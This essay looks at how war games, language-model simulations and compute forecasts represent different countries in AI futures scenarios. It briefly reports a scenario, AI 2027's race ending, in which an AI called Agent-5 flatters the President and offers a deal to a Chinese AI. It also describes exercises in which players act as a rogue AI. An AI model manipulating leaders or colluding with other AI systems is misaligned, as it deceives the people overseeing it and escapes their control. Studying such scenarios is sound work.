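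The structured game dropped these roles. Taiwan has no team, even though its factories are valuable enough to motivate an invasion, so no player can negotiate for it or destroy the machines before the Chinese army arrives. Avin and colleagues accept that the game takes the viewpoint of the powerful and leaves out marginalised people, and say that role play can be adapted to include them.

The AI Futures Project, whose tabletop exercises fed into *AI 2027*, lets a player take the part of the AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, described in 2025 playing a rogue AI for an afternoon. In Intelligence Rising, a dice roll can make an AI unsafe, but only a human player can make it flatter the President or offer a deal to a Chinese AI, as Agent-5 does in the race ending of *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project both ran its exercises and wrote the scenario, so any resemblance between the two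 doesn't show that such a deal is likely.

Other exercises put all the players on the same side. In RAND's 2025 exercise about a "robot insurgency", the players were senior American officials who had to advise the President during an AI-driven attack. This format is good for revealing disagreements within the US government, but the organisers script everything other governments do.

None of these designs shows how an Indian cabinet or the African Union would act. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want other teams to develop their own games so that results can be compared across different parts of the world. Representing India better would require both adding an Indian player to games in Cambridge and having Indian organisers decide what India can do and how likely those actions are to succeed.

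### Language models as players

Language models can play far more games than people can, and some researchers have had them act as countries. In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues invented eight countries named after colours. In each simulation, one model controlled all eight and chose their actions each day from a list that ranged from peaceful negotiation to a nuclear strike. A separate model described the consequences. Over 14 simulated days, all five models the team tested showed some tendency to escalate, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons.

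Since the countries were invented, the study can't show whether models treat real ones differently. A 2025 benchmark by Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, used real countries. The team asked seven models for advice in 400 expert-written situations on subjects such as military escalation and alliances. The models often recommended less aggressive action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. There are no correct answers to compare these recommendations with, so it is unclear whether the models make China too gentle or the United States too warlike. Either way, a game in which models played both countries would start with a bias.

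Where a model was developed doesn't explain its behaviour very well. Qwen2, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave some of the more aggressive advice, but so did one of Google's models and a small one from Meta. All the models in both studies are now at least two years old, and newer ones may behave differently.

American intelligence officers are already experimenting with this kind of game. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes a prototype in which language models play open-ended war games or assist human players. Users can swap models, so an organiser could have an American model play China, then repeat the game with a Chinese model and see which decisions changed. However, two models trained on much the same text could make the same mistake.

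### From a game back to a scenario

Games help scenario writers mainly because players make moves that the writers wouldn't have thought of. Suppose a planner in Delhi wants to know what would follow if India refused an American offer of chips. Writing alone, the planner might assume that Washington would raise its offer. In a game, the team playing the United States, under pressure, might instead approach Pakistan or threaten Indian companies that rent American cloud services. The planner could then ask diplomats which of these moves a real administration would consider and add the most plausible one to the scenario.

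How often a move occurs is much less useful. Even if the American team threatened Indian companies in 20 games out of 43, the planner couldn't conclude that the real chance was 47%. Players don't lose elections or lives when they guess wrong, and they know the game will soon end. Some may start a war just to see what happens. The organisers also set the odds for the dice rolls, so the results can't show how likely it is that a superintelligence would be safe, or that a Chinese raid on OpenBrain's computers would succeed.

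## How can geopolitical differences be put into numbers?

To represent a country in a numerical model, a modeller has to decide where its borders lie, what its starting conditions are and what could change how it develops. Each decision can alter the conclusions even if the data stay the same. Modellers of the world economy faced this problem fifty years ago.

### Three models of the same world

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) treated the world as a single unit. Its computer model linked population, natural resources, capital, agriculture and pollution, using a worldwide average for each. The model projected that if the trends since 1900 continued, industry would run short of resources, and population would fall as food and medical care became scarce. According to *Major Global Modeling Studies*, a 1982 review by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment,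 no combination of technical improvements delayed the collapse beyond 2100.

Because the model averages the whole world, it treats a food surplus in Canada as if it automatically fed people in Bangladesh, and can't show a famine in one country alongside a glut in another. The remedy was also set as a world average. To avoid collapse, industrial output per person had to stay at its 1975 level, so poor countries could industrialise only if rich ones produced less.

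In 1974 Mihajlo Mesarovic and Eduard Pestel divided the world into interdependent regions and projected a series of regional crises instead of a single global collapse. *Mankind at the turning point* (1975), the European Parliament's summary of their work, reports that if development followed its historical pattern, average incomes in the developed world would rise from five times those in Latin America to eight times within 50 years. They also projected that without grain imports, about 500 million children in South Asia would die from lack of food by 2025. They recommended investment aid and estimated that acting early would cost a fifth as much as acting late.

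Those 50 years have passed without a famine on anything like that scale, and India now exports more rice than any other country. The figure of 500 million applied only if imports failed, but the model projected that South Asia's food situation would worsen even with imports. Dividing the world into regions had exposed the differences between them, but Cole's *Global Futures Debate 1965–1976* finds that the projections mostly extended recent trends, with modest adjustments for particular countries.

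The third model came from the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina. At a 1970 meeting in Rio de Janeiro about the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, the Latin Americans present decided to build their own. *Latin American World Model* (Grondona, 2025) describes the result as a reply from the Third World. *Catastrophe or New Society?* (Herrera, Scolnik et al., 1976) argued that the main obstacles to a decent life were political, above all the unequal distribution of power between and within countries. It estimated how soon each part of the world could provide everyone with enough food, housing, education and health care if governments changed course in 1980. The model allocated workers and capital to raise life expectancy, whereas most models of the time would have maximised economic output.

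In the model, Latin America met these needs by 1992 and Africa by 2008. Asia failed, because by 2010 its farmers were using all the available land and the population was still growing. When Herrera and colleagues raised the assumed Asian harvest from four tonnes per hectare to six, Asia met every need by 2020.

Asia's failure depended partly on where Herrera and colleagues drew the borders. They divided the world into four blocs (the developed countries, Latin America, Africa and the rest of Asia) and had each rely mainly on its own resources. In the model, Latin America still had 63% of its potential farmland unused in 2060, and Africa 49%. With a single global food supply, that land would have fed Asia. Smaller regions might have revealed food exporters within Asia, but the modellers thought the data were too poor to divide the blocs further.

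Aid mattered much less than in Mesarovic and Pestel's work. When the developed countries gave 2% of their output to Africa and Asia, almost none of the dates changed, though Asia reached its housing target about 15 years earlier. Income distribution within each region had a far larger effect. If incomes stayed as unequal as in the 1960s, Africa would have to wait until 2046 and Latin America until 2043.

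Herrera and colleagues also ran their model with technological progress stopping in 2000. The developed countries still met their needs and Latin America met them late, but the economies of Africa and Asia collapsed. A global average would have hidden these differences between the four blocs.

The Bariloche model skipped the hardest part by assuming that governments everywhere adopted the right policies in 1980, after which differences between capitalist and socialist countries no longer mattered. Herrera and colleagues openly described what they wanted to happen and didn't explain how the world would get there. Their results show that a shortage of land or minerals need not keep Africa poor, but they are little help in estimating how likely African governments were to succeed.

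### Climate pathways and the inequality they start from

Climate researchers combine stories with regional models. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which Brian O'Neill and colleagues described in 2017, are five stories about the 21st century: sustainability, a middle road, regional rivalry, inequality and growth based on fossil fuels. Demographers and economists turn each story into projections of population, education and income for individual countries. Other teams then use these projections to estimate energy use and emissions by region.

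In the regional rivalry pathway, nationalism revives and governments prioritise their own security and their food and energy supplies. They trade less and invest less in education and technology. World population passes 12 billion by 2100, compared with about 7 billion in the sustainability pathway. In 2018 Joeri Rogelj and colleagues reported that warming could not be limited to 1.5°C in any model under regional rivalry. The initial political assumption made the target unreachable, whatever climate policy the modellers tried.

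The models can also carry present inequality into the future. The Indian researchers Tejal Kanitkar, Akhil Mythri and T. Jayaraman examined 556 pathways from the IPCC's sixth assessment. In these pathways, sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia, West Asia and the rest of developing Asia still have below-average incomes per person in 2050, although nearly 60% of the world's people will live there. Large gaps in energy use also remain. A model that starts from today's consumption and finds the cheapest way to cut emissions is not designed to close those gaps.

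Modellers reply that they are calculating where emissions cuts would be cheapest, and that who should pay is a separate question. Rich countries could pay for solar power in India, for example. The IPCC warned that most of its pathways make no explicit assumptions about global equity. Poor countries catch up with rich ones much faster in some of the underlying stories than in others.

The reply is reasonable about costs but doesn't fully address consumption. If a model fixes an Indian village's electricity demand at a low level, foreign money for a solar farm won't raise that demand. Modellers could borrow from the Bariloche team by first setting a minimum standard of living for every region, then looking for the cheapest cuts that respect it.

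### How a compute forecast assigns chips to countries

Forecasts of AI compute rely on similar assumptions. Romeo Dean's compute supplement to *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, works in roughly four steps:

1. *Estimate the world total.* Chips become 1.35 times as efficient each year and factories make 1.65 times as many, so compute grows about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.
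2. *Assign it to owners.* Microsoft, for example, spent $32 billion on AI servers in 2024 at about $39,000 per H100-equivalent, which gives roughly 800,000.
3. *Move rented chips to the companies that use them.* OpenAI gets much of Microsoft's compute this way.
4. *Estimate how much each user devotes to developing AGI.*

Political judgements enter mainly in the last two steps. At the end of 2024, China's four largest technology companies owned about 9% of the world's AI compute, and the "rest of the world" category accounted for about another 9%. Dean assigns half of the "rest of the world" compute to Chinese users, because so much of it is in Malaysia and Singapore, which gives a Chinese share of about 14%. If Chinese users had only a quarter of it, their share would be about 11%.

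The fourth step has a much bigger effect. In the forecast for 2027, China still uses about 13% of the world's compute but devotes 90% of it to AGI, which comes to 12% of the world total. The supplement gives the earlier share devoted to AGI as 20% in one place and 40% in another, which would give Chinese AGI projects about 3% or 5% of world compute. Most of China's rise in this forecast therefore comes from the assumption that Beijing will centralise its AI research.

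The online post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* objects that the production step almost completely ignores China. It points to a new Huawei system that could, in principle, rival Nvidia's within a few years. Dean counts Chinese chips when dividing up the total, but models production mainly through TSMC and the Korean memory maker SK Hynix. Defenders of the forecast answer that the Huawei system is only about half as cost-efficient as American companies' hardware, and that those companies invest four to five times as much. Together, these two advantages would give the United States eight to ten times as much new compute for now, but these figures don't cover how quickly Chinese factories will improve.

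Dean's supplement projected that the world's total AI compute would slightly more than double in 2025, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that it tripled. If China's stock had only doubled that year, its share of the total would have fallen by a third.

### What counts as China's share?

Published estimates of China's share range from 5% to 15%, largely because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* counts chips by owner, which leaves out any that Chinese companies rent from others.

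| What the estimate counts | China's share |
|---|---|
| Computing power of leading AI chips owned by Chinese companies, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | Just over 5% |
| Compute that has ended up in China since 2022 (Epoch AI) | About 10% |
| Electrical power of AI chips (Europe 2031, from Epoch AI's data) | About 11.5% |
| Compute used by Chinese companies, including abroad, late 2024 (Dean) | About 14% |
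| Performance of 500 AI supercomputers, 2025 (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) | 15% |

The dates and data also differ, but the choice of unit alone can double the figure. Europe 2031 puts China's share at 11.5% by electrical power but only about 5% by processing power, because Chinese hardware is less efficient. If both figures are right, China's chips need about two and a half times as much electricity as everyone else's to do the same work. Electrical power is the relevant measure for planning a grid, and processing power for estimating how large a model China could train.

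Forecasts for other countries depend even more on assumptions. An earlier version of Europe 2031's compute forecast describes unpublished work by the AI Futures Project, which starts in 2026 with 87% of compute in the United States. The table compares that work with Europe 2031's two branches, one where Europe continues on its present course and one where it builds far more data centres. All shares are measured by electrical power.

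| Region | AI Futures Project, 2026 | AI Futures Project, end of decade | Europe 2031, present course, 2031 | Europe 2031, ambitious Europe, 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 87% | 84% | Just under 70% | About 60% |
| China | 11% | Almost 16% | 15% | About 13.5% |
| Europe | About 2%, with all others | Close to 0%, with all others | Slightly above 5% | 15% |
| All others | (see above) | (see above) | About 11% | Slightly less than 11% |

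The two forecasts nearly agree on China, but the AI Futures Project leaves almost no compute for other countries because it assumes that practically all non-Chinese compute will be in the United States. Anyone who used these figures in a scenario would find that India and the Gulf monarchies had no compute to bargain with, and might not realize that this result follows from the assumption.

Europe 2031 instead adds up the European data centres that companies have built or announced, which total almost 21 gigawatts by 2031. For other countries, it lists very large projects in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, totalling nearly 24 gigawatts. An 11% share of the projected world total would be about 41 gigawatts, so more than 40% of that share would have to come from smaller or unannounced sites. Companies may also cancel some of the listed projects.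 The 11% is a rough guess, but it is easier to defend than a figure close to zero.

### Electricity

Dean calculates electricity demand from the number of chips, so a shortage of power never limits a country's compute. The supplement forecasts that AI will need 60 gigawatts worldwide by the end of 2027, 50 of them in the United States. It also forecasts that total American generating capacity will grow by about 70 gigawatts in under three years.

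Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda (2025), in *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight*, cite figures showing that since 2010 the United States has added only about 1 gigawatt of net power capacity a year, compared with 15 in Brazil and 50 in China. In *AI 2027*, China's development zone draws 4 gigawatts in 2027, according to the notes by Kokotajlo and Lifland. China adds that much capacity in about a month at its average rate, so electricity would be a much smaller problem for it than the shortage of chips it faces in the scenario.

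An invented example shows how a power shortage might change countries' shares of working compute. Suppose the world has 100 million H100-equivalents, of which 80 million are in the United States, 12 million in China and 8 million elsewhere. The American chips need 48 gigawatts but only 36 are available, so 20 million sit idle. China's share of working compute rises from 12% to 15%. But if American companies move the idle chips to the Gulf, Canada and Brazil, China stays at 12% while the other countries go from 8% to 28%. An American power shortage could therefore help third countries more than China, as long as export controls keep the chips out of China.

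Kalra and colleagues argue that past market trends are a poor guide to what China or the Gulf monarchies could build, because their governments can override the market. China completed a 1,287-mile power line in under three years, while a 732-mile American line took more than 15 years from proposal to groundbreaking. They admit that they chose well-documented cases linked to national strategy, which probably makes state planning look more effective than it is. The Saudi government has scaled back one of their examples, the desert city Neom, even as its expected cost has risen to $1 trillion. China also wastes renewable power that its grid can't carry. A forecaster could reasonably widen the range for these countries, but shouldn't simply raise the estimate.

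### Forecasting when nobody knows who will lead

Planners can vary a strategic parameter such as who leads in AI from one scenario to the next. A forecaster who needs one number can combine the cases with this formula:

P(outcome) = Σ P(case) × P(outcome given case)

The cases must cover every possibility without overlapping. Suppose the outcome is a treaty by the end of 2032 in which the United States and China accept inspections of their most advanced AI projects. All the probabilities below are invented.

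| Case | Chance of the case | Chance of a treaty in that case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States more than a year ahead of China | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Neither more than a year ahead | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| China more than a year ahead | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **19%** |

An analyst who considered only the first case would put the chance of a treaty at 10%, about half the full figure. The table also helps people find out why they disagree. If a second analyst disagrees with the original estimate about technology and gives the three cases 25%, 50% and 25%, the total rises to 22.5%. If a third accepts the original chances for the cases but disagrees with both about diplomacy, and thinks near-equality makes a treaty 50% likely, the total is 27%.

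As in a single story, countries that the forecaster leaves out still affect the odds. For example, the 30% in the second row might be a weighted average of two possibilities. The Gulf monarchies might have a 60% chance of agreeing to refuse banned projects, with a treaty 40% likely if they agree and 15% likely if they don't. The overall chance of a treaty is then 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 15% = 30%. A forecaster who assumed the Gulf's cooperation would have said 40%.

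The table doesn't show that letting China catch up would make a treaty more likely. Better relations might make a treaty more likely and also lead Washington to sell China more chips, which would help it catch up.

The forecasting site Metaculus asks some questions in this conditional form. Forecasters give one probability for an event if a condition holds and another if it doesn't, but the site can score only the estimate for the case that occurs. If China never takes a clear lead, the 20% in the third row can't be tested.

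### Forecasts about particular countries

The best-known Metaculus questions on AGI are about when a system will pass certain tests, wherever its developer is, so the forecasts don't show whether that developer is likely to be American or Chinese. Adding a country to the question makes it harder to settle. A company might have Chinese founders, headquarters in Singapore and American chips in a Malaysian data centre. The question's writer would need to specify in advance which of these determines the company's country.

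China's lag in AI is easier to turn into a forecasting question, because Epoch AI estimates that it has averaged seven months since 2023. Forecasters could estimate the chance that Epoch's index will show a lag of more than seven months at the end of 2028, both overall and if the United States relaxes its export controls. This question would not cover models that companies keep in-house.

### Who makes the forecasts?

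Many expert panels on AI include *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The first superforecasters were volunteers in a tournament that US intelligence funded from 2011. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that about three-quarters of the tournament's participants were US citizens. The Forecasting Research Institute, which has run several large studies of AI forecasts, describes the experts on its regular AI panel by occupation: computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers. It would also help to know how many of them have lived or worked in China when they forecast what the Chinese government will do.

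Some evidence suggests that nationality affects AI researchers' forecasts. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task. The median answer was 30 years for Asian respondents and 74 for North Americans. Among the two largest national groups, it was 28 years for researchers from China and 76 for those from the United States.

That is a large gap, though the survey is ten years old and covered only timing. It shows that the make-up of a panel can change its answer, but not that forecasters favour their own countries, or which group was closer to the truth. If 80 Americans put the chance of a treaty at 10% and 20 Chinese forecasters put it at 30%, the average is 14%, but it would be 20% if the two groups had equal weight. Neither weighting is obviously right, so the organisers should publish both groups' answers beside the average.
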